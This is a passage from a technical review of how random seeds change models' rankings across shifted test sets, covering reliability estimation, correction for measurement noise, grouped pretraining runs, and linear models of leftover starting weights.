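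The tests offer agents objects that each match only part of the goal they were trained on. For example, an agent trained to reach a yellow line might have to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its preference score is the share of 1,000 new mazes in which it reaches a given object first. Agents sometimes step on the other object by accident, so about 80% counts as a full preference. Competence is measured separately by the number of steps taken to reach an object, which is about 4 for trained agents and 96 for random movement.

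The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, and most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this difference to how the agents receive images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't favour one strongly enough to determine which the agent uses.

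They trained another 100 agents to reach a yellow line on plain black backgrounds, then gave them two tests, one with a red line against a green line and one with a yellow gem against a red line. Regressing one preference on the other gave an R² of 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75. This is one of the few direct measurements of agreement between two shifted tests across many fully trained seeds. The agreement is strong, and it makes sense because an agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line on black, so it should choose the green line in one test and the gem in the other.

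The grids don't explain all of the agents' preferences. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one grid. They split about evenly when offered a yellow line or a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain.

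The paper's largest experiment trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three grids, then tested each agent on 11 choices between two objects. Scores on these tests could be compared in 55 pairs, with enough agents to detect correlations as small as 0.09, but the paper instead uses them to look for unusual agents. Two agents very strongly preferred blue lines, but only one of them broke down when it had to choose between a red line and a green one. Agent-439 was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

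Each test used 1,000 mazes, so Agent-439's preference is not a measurement error. It is much less certain how rare such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The search also covered many kinds of odd behaviour, so it was likely to find an agent that was unique in some way.

### Why the largest models get one training run

Studies with many seeds mostly use small models, or repeat only the cheaper fine-tuning.

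| Study | Largest model | Runs per setting | Correlation between tests across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Small maze agent | 100 or 512 full trainings | One pair of tests |
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-base, about 110 million weights | 25 pretrainings, 5 fine-tunings each | Not reported |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 410 million weights | 10 pretrainings | Not reported, but the average for four tasks can be derived |
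| Chang and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 3 pretrainings, usually 2 safety trainings each | Not reported |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 3 billion weights | 5 pretrainings, 5 fine-tunings each | Not reported |
| *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* | 3.2 billion weights | 10 fine-tunings | Not reported |

The main reason is the computing time each training run needs. A maze agent takes about 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Pretraining each MultiBERTs model took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, and each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, according to Chang and colleagues.

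The computation needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of text. Madaan's runs used 210 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A model with ten times the weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 700 times as much computation, or more than 10 million A100-hours for every extra seed. A developer with that much computing power can usually gain more by training a better model than by training the same one again.

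Repeating only the safety training takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining, but in Chang's experiment it also changed the pattern of successful jailbreaks much less. If larger models behave the same way, a developer who repeats only the safety training will see only a small part of the variation and may conclude that the seed hardly matters.

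## How much of the weak correlation is measurement noise?

Two tests can appear unrelated even when the same seeds really do well on both. The study may have too few seeds to detect the relationship, or the tests may have too few examples to rank the seeds reliably. Training more seeds fixes only the first problem, because a test with too few examples pulls the measured correlation towards zero however many seeds are tested.

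### What ten, fifty or a hundred seeds can show

To put a confidence interval around a correlation r, statisticians usually apply the Fisher transformation,

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

With n independent seeds and roughly normal scores, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The 95% interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts each end back into a correlation. For a measured correlation of zero from ten seeds, the margin for z is 1.96/√7 = 0.74, so the interval for the correlation runs from −0.63 to 0.63.

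| Seeds | True correlations compatible with a measured zero | Chance that the better of two seeds on one test is also better on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 | 16 to 84% |
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 | 28 to 72% |
| 30 | −0.36 to 0.36 | 38 to 62% |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 41 to 59% |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 44 to 56% |
| 1,000 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 48 to 52% |

A measured correlation of zero from ten seeds rules out very little. High correlations are uncertain too: a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from 0.34 to 0.95 with ten seeds, and from 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 seeds.

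A study can also easily miss a modest correlation. If the true correlation is 0.3, the chance of getting a significant result is about 13% with ten seeds, 56% with 50, and 86% with 100. To have an 80% chance, a study needs about 85 seeds if the true correlation is 0.3 and about 780 if it is 0.1.

Ten seeds can be enough to distinguish a very strong correlation from a moderate one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports correlations of 0.963 and 0.455, which become 1.99 and 0.49 under Fisher's z-transformation. If they come from separate sets of ten models, the difference of 1.50 has a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/7) = 0.53. A difference of 2.8 standard errors is unlikely to be chance, so the strength of agreement probably varies between cases.

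### Luck with the test examples

A model's accuracy is an average of right and wrong answers, and different seeds get different borderline examples right. Zhou and colleagues split the resulting variance into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Across seeds, the variance of accuracy on N examples is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × (sum of Var(Cᵢ)) + (2/N²) × (sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all pairs i < j).

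The *independent part*, which contains the Var(Cᵢ) terms, is what would remain if models got each example right or wrong independently of the others. The *covariance part* comes from examples that models tend to get right or wrong together.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and each seed gets each one right half the time. If the answers are independent, the variance of the score is 100 × 0.25/100² = 0.0025, so the standard deviation across seeds is 5 percentage points. If the questions instead form four groups of 25, and a seed gets a whole group right or wrong together, the score is an average of four coin flips. The mean is still 50%, but the variance is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 25 points.

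HANS is an extreme case of such grouping because its sentences were generated from templates. For BERT-base, the independent part alone would give a spread of 0.10 points on HANS, where the observed spread was 1.51, and 0.18 points on MNLI, where it was 0.24. Zhou and colleagues also found that predictions on HANS examples from the same template tended to change together during training.

The total covariance is much more informative than any one pair of examples, including the most correlated pair they print. That pair's covariance is 0.278, the highest that ten seeds can give, which means that the same five seeds got both examples right and the other five got both wrong. If two unrelated examples are each answered correctly by five of the ten seeds, those will be the same five seeds once in 252 times. HANS has about 450 million pairs, so many such matches could occur by chance.

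### From one test set to the whole distribution

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), the first version of Jordan's paper on the 1,000 ResNet-18s, showed why the covariance part is almost exactly what we need to measure real differences between seeds.

Let A be a model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over every example that the test could have drawn. The variance of A across seeds is the *distribution-wise variance*. A developer sees only the accuracy on a particular set of n randomly drawn examples, whose variance is the average of n² covariances:

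1. In n of them, the formula pairs an example with itself. Their average is the typical variance of a single example, V.
2. In the other n(n − 1), it pairs two different random examples. Their average covariance equals Var(A), because A is itself an average over all possible examples.

Averaged over all the test sets that someone might draw, this gives

observed variance = (1 − 1/n) × Var(A) + (1/n) × V.

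If pᵢ is the share of seeds that get example i right, the variance of that example is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Rearranging gives Jordan's estimator:

Var(A) = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) × (sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))].

The expression in brackets is the covariance part from Zhou and colleagues. The estimator is unbiased, so its errors would average to zero over many test sets. With only a few seeds, both variances need the usual correction of dividing by the number of seeds minus one.

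We can now define a test's *reliability*, which is the share of its observed variance across seeds that reflects real differences between the models:

reliability = Var(A) / observed variance.

Reliability ranges from 0, where the seeds' order is pure luck, to 1, where a new test set of the same kind would rank them in the same order.

### Sixty thousand runs on CIFAR-10

Jordan trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation in test accuracy across seeds was 0.149 points, and the best and worst seeds were 1.4 points apart. The estimated real standard deviation was 0.033 points, which gives a reliability of (0.033/0.149)², or about 0.05. The other 95% or so of the variance in the ranking scores was noise from which 10,000 images happened to be in the test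 set.

Jordan checked for measurement noise by splitting the test images in half. The network that did best on one half was no better than average on the other. The top quarter of networks on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other.

After four epochs, the observed spread was 0.56 points and the real spread was 0.52, a reliability of 0.86. Seeds differ in general quality when training stops early, but most of that difference disappears with more training.

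Whether a fully trained network classified one image correctly was also almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, the networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.84%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than 2 percentage points from the rate expected under independence.

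This result conflicts with Picard's (2021) conclusion, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and found accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. In a longer training set-up with 500 seeds, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off.

A stable spread doesn't show that, because luck with borderline images also persists after training converges. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the error rate, Jordan's figures imply a noise spread of about 0.19 points for Picard's longer runs, and Picard observed 0.20. His extreme seeds are also unsurprising, because 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.23 points would typically cover a range of about 1.8 points.

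Picard is still right that a lucky seed can produce an apparent improvement large enough to publish, whether or not the model would do better on new images.

Jordan also argues that this noise is unavoidable. When 30 to 40% of independently trained networks call an image a dog, it really is a dog about 30 to 40% of the time. The networks therefore have to disagree about uncertain images, and their scores on a finite test have to vary. For two-class problems with no real differences between seeds, he derives a noise variance of

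error rate / (2n).

This estimate closely matched the observed variance on 126 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. The textbook binomial formula, error rate × (1 − error rate)/n, gave a variance about twice as large because it doesn't account for the many images that are easy for every seed.

### Similar instability in two BERTs, with different causes

The same method distinguishes two cases that look alike in a table of results. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another.

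| Model | Observed spread on 408 validation pairs | Estimated real spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 0.07 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 0.86 |

The observed spreads for BERT-base and BERT-large differ by a factor of less than three, but BERT-large has 99 times as much distribution-wise variance. Ranking seeds on the validation pairs is therefore meaningful for BERT-large but mostly not for BERT-base.

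The test scores are consistent with this. The top 15% of a normal distribution average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 15% of BERT-base seeds should keep an advantage of about 1.55 × 0.80 × 0.07 = 0.09 points on new data. Jordan found that the top 15% of seeds on the validation set beat the average on the separate test set by 0.09 points.

### Quick checks when there are few seeds

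Few studies can do 1,000 runs, but a simple upper limit on the noise is often enough to tell whether seeds really differ. If the average accuracy on n test examples is p, the variance from independent errors on those examples can't exceed p(1 − p)/n. Any observed variance well above this limit must include real differences between seeds.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with new seeds and always chose the likeliest next word, so text generation added no randomness. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote as their error bar. The paper correctly attributes all of this variance to training, but part of it could still be luck with the benchmark's particular questions. If the usual error bar is the p(1 − p)/n above, luck can account for at most about half of the variance, so the reliability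 is at least about 0.5.

The limit is even more useful for the image corruptions. For the 50 ResNets, it shows that reliability is at least 0.99 on pixelation, 0.97 on contrast and 0.96 on motion blur. On brightness, where the seeds differ little, it shows only that reliability is at least 0.47.

D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test on ObjectNet for a similar purpose. It compared the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell on the models at random. The observed spread was larger than expected for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001). On ordinary ImageNet the p-values were 0.20 and 0.47, so the test found no sign of real differences between models to rank.

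With language models, researchers can also test every pair of seeds for a significant difference. If all the seeds are equally good, about 5% of pairs should differ at the 5% level. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found more significant pairs than expected on NQ, a question-answering test, and fewer than expected on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. This suggests that a seed's rank on HellaSwag means little, even if one seed clearly has the highest score.

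### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose each measured score is a true score plus noise, and the noise on one test is unrelated to the noise on the other. The noise then adds nothing to the covariance between the tests, but it widens the spread of each. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

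This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. The square root is a ceiling because it is the correlation we would expect to observe if the true scores were perfectly correlated.

The ten BERT-base seeds from Zhou and colleagues give each language test a reliability of 1 − (independent part/observed spread)², with both quantities expressed as standard deviations.

| Test | Observed spread, in points | Independent part, in points | Reliability | Ceiling for correlation with HANS |
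|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 0.996 | – |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Negation | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Length mismatch | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Spelling errors | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Even if the seeds' true order were the same on MNLI and HANS, noise would lower the measured correlation to about 0.66. Noise can therefore make a correlation between ordinary accuracy and a stress test look much weaker than it is. It has almost no effect on the correlation between HANS and numerical reasoning, which could measure as high as 0.99.

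These reliabilities are rough because they come from only ten seeds. With ten normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.83 times the observed one, so the reliability for MNLI could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.83. The SNLI estimate is so rough that its independent part (0.13 points) is larger than its observed spread (0.11), which would make the real variance negative. The same uncertainty matters much less for HANS, where the reliability could be from 0.99 to 0.999, and for numerical reasoning, where it stays above 0.98. Reliability is therefore still higher on the unstable stress tests than for ordinary accuracy.

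If D'Amour's BERT models had similar reliabilities, we could correct their correlations for noise by dividing them by the ceiling. The correlation between MNLI and HANS would rise from 0.07 to 0.11, and the top of its interval from 0.27 to 0.41. The true relationship could therefore be moderate, but not strong. The correlation between HANS and numerical reasoning would remain zero.

The correction also weakens the earlier suspicion that noise explains the weak correlation on the length test. If each version of the test has a reliability of 0.75, noise alone would lower a perfect correlation between them to 0.75, well above the 0.3 that D'Amour and colleagues found. Either the test was less reliable for their models, or the models' ranking on long premises really does depend on the kind of text.

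Noise weakens the correlation much more for fully trained image models. Jordan observed a spread of 0.118 points on ordinary ImageNet, but the real spread was 0.034, so the reliability is about 0.08. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images and therefore roughly five times the noise variance, which gives a reliability of about 0.07. The correlation between the two sets then has a ceiling of about 0.08, so R² would be below 0.01 even if the true ranking of the seeds were identical on both.

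Measurement noise can't explain the weak correlation between ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, which rank the seeds in largely unrelated ways. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 0.25. With about 18,500 usable photographs and 50,000 drawings, the standard deviation of the noise is therefore at most 0.37 points on ObjectNet and 0.22 on ImageNet-Sketch. The real spreads across seeds are 0.179 and 0.257 points, so the reliabilities are at least 0.19 and 0.57. With those reliabilities, the tests would show a correlation of at least 0.33 if their true accuracies were perfectly correlated. The observed R² of 0.001 is a correlation of about 0.03, or at most about 0.10 after correcting for noise. Allowing for the uncertainty from 1,000 seeds raises that limit only to about 0.3.

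### New examples or new kinds of example?

Reliability also depends on what counts as repeating the test. The reliability of 0.996 for HANS means that new sentences from the same templates would rank the seeds almost identically, but a different set of grammatical constructions might not.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) handles this problem for reinforcement-learning agents by testing every seed on the same maps. It separates four sources of variance: real differences between seeds, maps that are hard for every seed, maps that suit particular seeds, and randomness between repeated evaluations of the same weights. A map that suits particular seeds can change the seeds' ranking, and repeating the evaluation on that map doesn't remove the effect.

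The same approach would suit the hospital data, with slides in place of maps. Suppose real differences between seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each seed's luck with an individual slide has one of 10 points (both values invented). With ten slides and a negligible amount of other noise, the reliability is

5² / (5² + 10²/10) = 25/35 = 0.71.

Adding patches from the same ten slides wouldn't improve this figure. With 40 slides it would be 0.91.

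### Tests that share sentences or photographs

The attenuation formula assumes that the noise on the two tests is unrelated. That assumption fails when both tests alter the same photographs or sentences. A seed that happens to suit those particular examples will gain on both tests, which can raise the correlation. If the reliabilities are a and b, and the noise on the two tests has a correlation of k,

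observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b) + k × √((1 − a) × (1 − b)).

If the true correlation were zero and k were 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.5, but only 0.006 with reliabilities of 0.99. Shared photographs therefore can't affect the correlation much for pixelation and contrast, though they might for brightness.

The language tests offer a way to look for this effect. The matched stress tests alter sentences from the matched MNLI test, and the mismatched ones use other sentences. D'Amour and colleagues report how well accuracy on the matched MNLI test predicts accuracy on each version of the stress tests.

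| Stress test | Correlation when the sentences are shared | Correlation when they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Negation | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | −0.07 |

Shared sentences can't explain the result for spelling, which is just as strong without them. They might explain the result for length, but the evidence is weak. The gap for length is the largest of five, and gaps this large can arise by chance when each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2.

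### One hundred models from five pretrainings

D'Amour's 100 language models are 20 fine-tunings of each of five pretrained BERTs. Models with the same pretraining tend to have similar scores, so they provide less information about the correlation than 100 independent models would. If the pretraining seed completely determined the scores, there would be only five different models, and a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with any true correlation from −0.88 to 0.88.

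D'Amour and colleagues give an F statistic for each test, which compares the variance between pretrainings with the variance within them. It would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. It was 1.7 for matched MNLI, 5.0 for HANS and 25.1 for matched spelling errors. They caution against treating the accompanying p-values as formal tests, but we can use F to estimate the share c of the variance that comes from pretraining:

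c = (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20).

If two tests are truly unrelated, and their shares are c₁ and c₂, the 100 models carry about as much information as

100 / (1 + 19 × c₁ × c₂)

independent ones.

| Pair of tests | Shares from pretraining | Equivalent number of independent models | Range compatible with a measured zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 0.03 and 0.16 | 90 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| HANS and numerical reasoning | 0.16 and 0.36 | 47 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
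| Negation and word overlap | 0.48 and 0.31 | 26 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| Spelling errors and negation | 0.55 and 0.48 | 17 | −0.48 to 0.48 |

All tests that come in two versions are matched here. Five pretrainings are too few to estimate the shares accurately, so the last two columns are approximate. The moderate correlation between negation and word overlap still looks real, but the correlation of about 0.4 between spelling errors and negation could be chance.

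The zero correlation measured between HANS and numerical reasoning is also imprecise. Noise in the tests does not explain it, but the result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.25.

The high F for spelling also helps explain why D'Amour's two spelling tests correlated at 0.8, even though the spelling test had a reliability of only 0.38 for Zhou's BERT-base models. Zhou and colleagues used one pretrained model for all ten seeds, while D'Amour's models came from five pretraining runs, which added large real differences between them. A test can therefore be too noisy to rank fine-tunings of one model but reliable enough to rank models with different pretraining.

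The remedy is to calculate two correlations. The first, across the five pretraining averages, shows whether pretraining seeds keep their ranking, although five averages are too few to measure this precisely. The second does the same for fine-tuning seeds, using each model's score minus the average of the 20 models that share its pretraining. This subtraction leaves the equivalent of about 95 independent models, and the result applies only to choosing between fine-tunings of the same pretrained model.

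### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each seed and a column for each test example. Other researchers can then calculate every cross-test correlation and reliability. For 50 seeds and the 30,000 examples in HANS, the table holds 1.5 million ones and zeros, which fit in under 200 kilobytes. The file should also record which models share a pretraining run and which examples share a template, photograph, slide or patient.

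Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the independent and covariance parts of the variance alongside the mean. The two parts give the reliability directly. A paper should also report each cross-test correlation before and after correction for noise, both with confidence intervals that allow for grouped seeds. The uncorrected value matters to a developer who must choose a model using only those tests, while the corrected value is better evidence about the models. If the reliability is close to zero, the corrected value is too unstable to use and can exceed 1.

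A study can also estimate how reliable its rankings are by splitting each test in half. If scores on the two halves correlate at h across seeds, the reliability of the full test is about 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 0.75. Examples from the same template or slide should stay in the same half, because otherwise a seed's luck with them affects both halves and inflates the correlation. When two tests use the same photographs, the study can use half of the photographs for each test, with no overlap, so that a seed's luck with particular photographs can't raise the correlation between the tests.

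## Why do tests disagree across seeds when they often agree across different models?

Noise can't explain the weak correlation between scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, so models trained from different seeds must differ in what they handle well. But among networks of different designs, those that do better on one shifted test usually do better on others too. Simple mathematical models can produce both results, though it is unclear how well they describe deep networks.

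### Weights that training never changes

Linear regression is far simpler than a neural network, so the calculation here is only an illustration. The model predicts w·x, which means that it multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. We measure every feature from its average in the training data. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly makes the change

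change in w = −η × average over the training examples of (w·x − y) × x,

where y is the correct answer and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Every change is a sum of multiples of training inputs. If the training photographs never vary in tint, then tint is zero in every x and its weight never changes. At the end of training, it still has the random value that the seed gave it.

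Suppose there are d such unused directions, and let u be the weights left over in them. Suppose also that the true weights there are zero, because a tint doesn't change the right answer, and that there is enough training data to get all the other weights exactly right. Every seed then makes the same predictions on ordinary data. If a stress test adds a shift δ to every input, each prediction moves by an unwanted u·δ, and the mean squared error rises by

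(u·δ)².

For example, suppose the unused directions are tint and haze. Seed 1 has leftover weights of 0.9 for tint and 0.1 for haze, and seed 2 has 0.2 and 0.8. One unit of tint adds 0.81 to seed 1's error and 0.04 to seed 2's, while one unit of haze adds 0.01 to seed 1's error and 0.64 to seed 2's. The models tie on ordinary data, but seed 2 does better on the tint test and seed 1 does better on the haze test.

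To get the correlation across many seeds, assume that the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution with a mean of zero. The correlation between u·δ₁ and u·δ₂ is then the cosine of the angle between the parts of the two shifts that lie in the unused directions. Squaring two such quantities also squares their correlation, so

correlation between the two tests = cos²(angle).

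| Angle between the shifts | Correlation across seeds | Chance that the better of two seeds on one test is also better on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 72% |
| 45° | 0.50 | 63% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 56% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |

(Squared errors are not normally distributed, so the last column uses ½ + 2 × ((90° − angle)/180°)² instead of the earlier formula.)

Two shifts in random directions tend to be nearly perpendicular when d is large. The squared cosines between a shift and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average correlation is 1/d, which is 0.5 with two unused directions and 0.01 with a hundred. This would fit the earlier results, where the two antonym tests agreed but blur and contrast showed no detectable agreement.

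Real training data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but training removes little of the starting weight in directions where they vary only slightly. If the inputs have variance λ in some direction, uncorrelated with their variation in other directions, each step multiplies the leftover weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, about 90% of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps. A starting weight of 0.9 would then add about 0.00007 to the error on ordinary data, but about 0.66 after a shift of one unit in that direction.

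D'Amour and colleagues give an example from genetics where this plausibly happens. They used linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. When two variants occur together in the training data, the difference between them hardly varies, so it barely matters which one gets the weight. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models, each using one randomly chosen variant from every cluster of related ones. The models were about equally accurate on a British test group, which resembled the training group, but their accuracy varied much more on a non-British group. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. These models differed in their inputs, not their seed. The experiment also tested only one new population, so it can't show whether two shifts would rank the models alike.

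### A shift aimed at one model

In the linear example, the shift of a given size that harms a seed most points along that seed's own leftover weights. With 100 unused directions, the same shift adds on average only a hundredth as much error to another seed.

D'Amour and colleagues derive a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights W are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the second-layer weights θ. The prediction is

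f(x) = θ·σ(Wx),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry of Wx. When there are more neurons than training examples, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent from θ = 0 finds the smallest one. The seed therefore matters only through W, which determines the features that the second layer can use.

In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two random choices of W give the same ordinary error, but the resulting prediction functions are about as unrelated as that error allows. D'Amour and colleagues then construct a small shift that targets one network and is the same for every input. It roughly triples that network's error and barely affects a network with an independent W.

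If someone built one such shift against each of two seeds, the two tests would rank those seeds in opposite orders. Across 50 seeds, the correlation between the tests would be about −0.02, because on each test the targeted model would score worse and the other 49 would be roughly equal.

This proves that models with equal ordinary error can have very different weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues argue that something similar happens in modern systems, but that is a large step from this proof, because nobody designs blur or a new hospital's scanner to harm one particular seed, and a random shift would be nearly perpendicular to every seed's weak direction.

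### New kinds of input and new proportions

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove that starting weights also survive in logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no answers. If the training inputs leave some directions unused, gradient descent ends at

final weights = weights determined by the training data + starting weights in the unused directions.

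The proof compares two runs, one of which starts with zeros in the unused directions. Weights in those directions don't affect any prediction on the training data, so both runs make the same update at every step and the difference between them stays constant. The same reasoning applies to the regression example. The theorem also assumes that the training loss has a minimum, which is false if a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly.

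Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied pretraining, which replaces random starting weights with better ones. Their theorem suggests that pretraining should help only under an *out-of-support* shift, where the test includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. Night-time photographs, for example, are out-of-support for a model trained on daytime ones. An *in-support* shift only changes how often familiar inputs occur. For example, 90% of the cats in a training set might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, and a test might reverse those proportions.

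On some altered versions of ImageNet, pretrained models did much better than expected of models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary images. This happened when the images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. The pretrained models did hardly any better than expected when the tint was familiar but no longer went with the same labels, or when only the proportions of the classes changed.

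These experiments varied pretraining, not the seed. If random starting weights matter in the same way, models trained from different seeds should differ more on out-of-support shifts. Two datasets fit this prediction. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models do substantially better than expected, and Jordan found a true seed spread of 0.257 points. On ImageNet-V2, none of 55 pretrained models did better than expected by more than 1.8 points, and the true seed spread was 0.071 points.

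Two datasets are weak evidence, but a better test would be fairly easy to run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the images in each shifted set that look like ordinary ImageNet photographs from those that don't. Someone could score Jordan's 1,000 models on each group separately and see whether the seeds differ more on the images that don't resemble ImageNet.

### Where the linear picture may fail

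HANS doesn't fit this explanation well. "The doctor visited the lawyer" is an ordinary English sentence, and the main change from MNLI is that shared words no longer go with entailment. That looks more like an in-support shift, where the linear model predicts that seeds will agree. But the accuracy of McCoy's seeds ranged from 0 to 66% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. This may be because MNLI has so few counterexamples to the shortcut that a model can ignore them with almost no increase in training loss, much as it can ignore a direction with very little variance.

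The linear example also gives too large a seed spread, relative to the average harm, to match the image corruptions. In that example, the standard deviation of the added error across seeds is about 1.4 times its average, so a shift that greatly harms some seeds barely affects others. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of D'Amour's 50 ResNets by 56 points, with a spread of only 2.4 points across seeds. Accuracy and squared error aren't directly comparable, but most of the harm was clearly common to all the seeds.

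Deep networks also learn their own features, so there is no fixed set of unused directions in which to measure an angle. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually erase leftover weights in a linear model. Jordan wrote in 2023 that the reason for the larger seed spread on shifted data was unknown. Leftover starting weights are a possible cause, but none of these results shows that they are the cause in deep networks. Researchers could test this by measuring the angle between two shifts in a network's internal features, for many pairs of shifts, and checking whether smaller angles go with higher correlations across seeds.

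### Two groups among 100 BERTs

Another approach is to look for differences between the trained models themselves. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with McCoy's 100 fine-tuned BERTs. They took each pair of models, A and B, and mixed their weights in different proportions:

mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B).

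They then measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way from A to B, the two models lie in the same *basin*, a connected region of weights that all work well. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the height of these barriers, without using any HANS results, and found one group of 88 models and another of 12. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the spread across seeds in brackets.

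| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, misleading lexical overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |

Juneja and colleagues think that models in the smaller group treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger group take some account of grammar. This would explain why models in the smaller group tend to do better on the constituent examples in HANS, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran". To make the mistake these examples test for, a model has to recognise "the artist slept" as a clause.

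Group membership therefore predicts results on two kinds of HANS examples, but in opposite directions. It poorly predicts results on the third kind, the subsequence examples. The groups also differ slightly on ordinary data, by half a point on MNLI. But if the smaller group were simply worse, it should also do worse on the constituent examples.

They also correlated the models' scores on the three heuristics, a coarser comparison than correlating all thirty subcases. Seeds that resisted the subsequence shortcut tended to resist the other two. Seeds that resisted the constituent shortcut tended to do badly on MNLI and most of the other tests.

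The linear example can't produce such negative correlations when the starting weights are centred on the true ones, because the correlation is then a squared cosine, which is never below zero. It can if the weights are centred elsewhere, perhaps because pretraining has given every seed the same bias. For example, if two shifts are 120° apart and the average unwanted change in the prediction is two standard deviations on each, the correlation between the tests is about −0.42, compared with 0.25 for centred weights.

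Group membership explains only about 29% of the variance in HANS scores on lexical overlap. From the table, the variance between the two groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² = 44, and the average variance within them is 108. The total of 152 gives a standard deviation of 12.3 points, which agrees with the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues reported. If membership also explained 29% of the variance on another test, it would contribute only 0.29, positive or negative, to the correlation between the two tests. Most of the differences are among the 88 models in the larger group.

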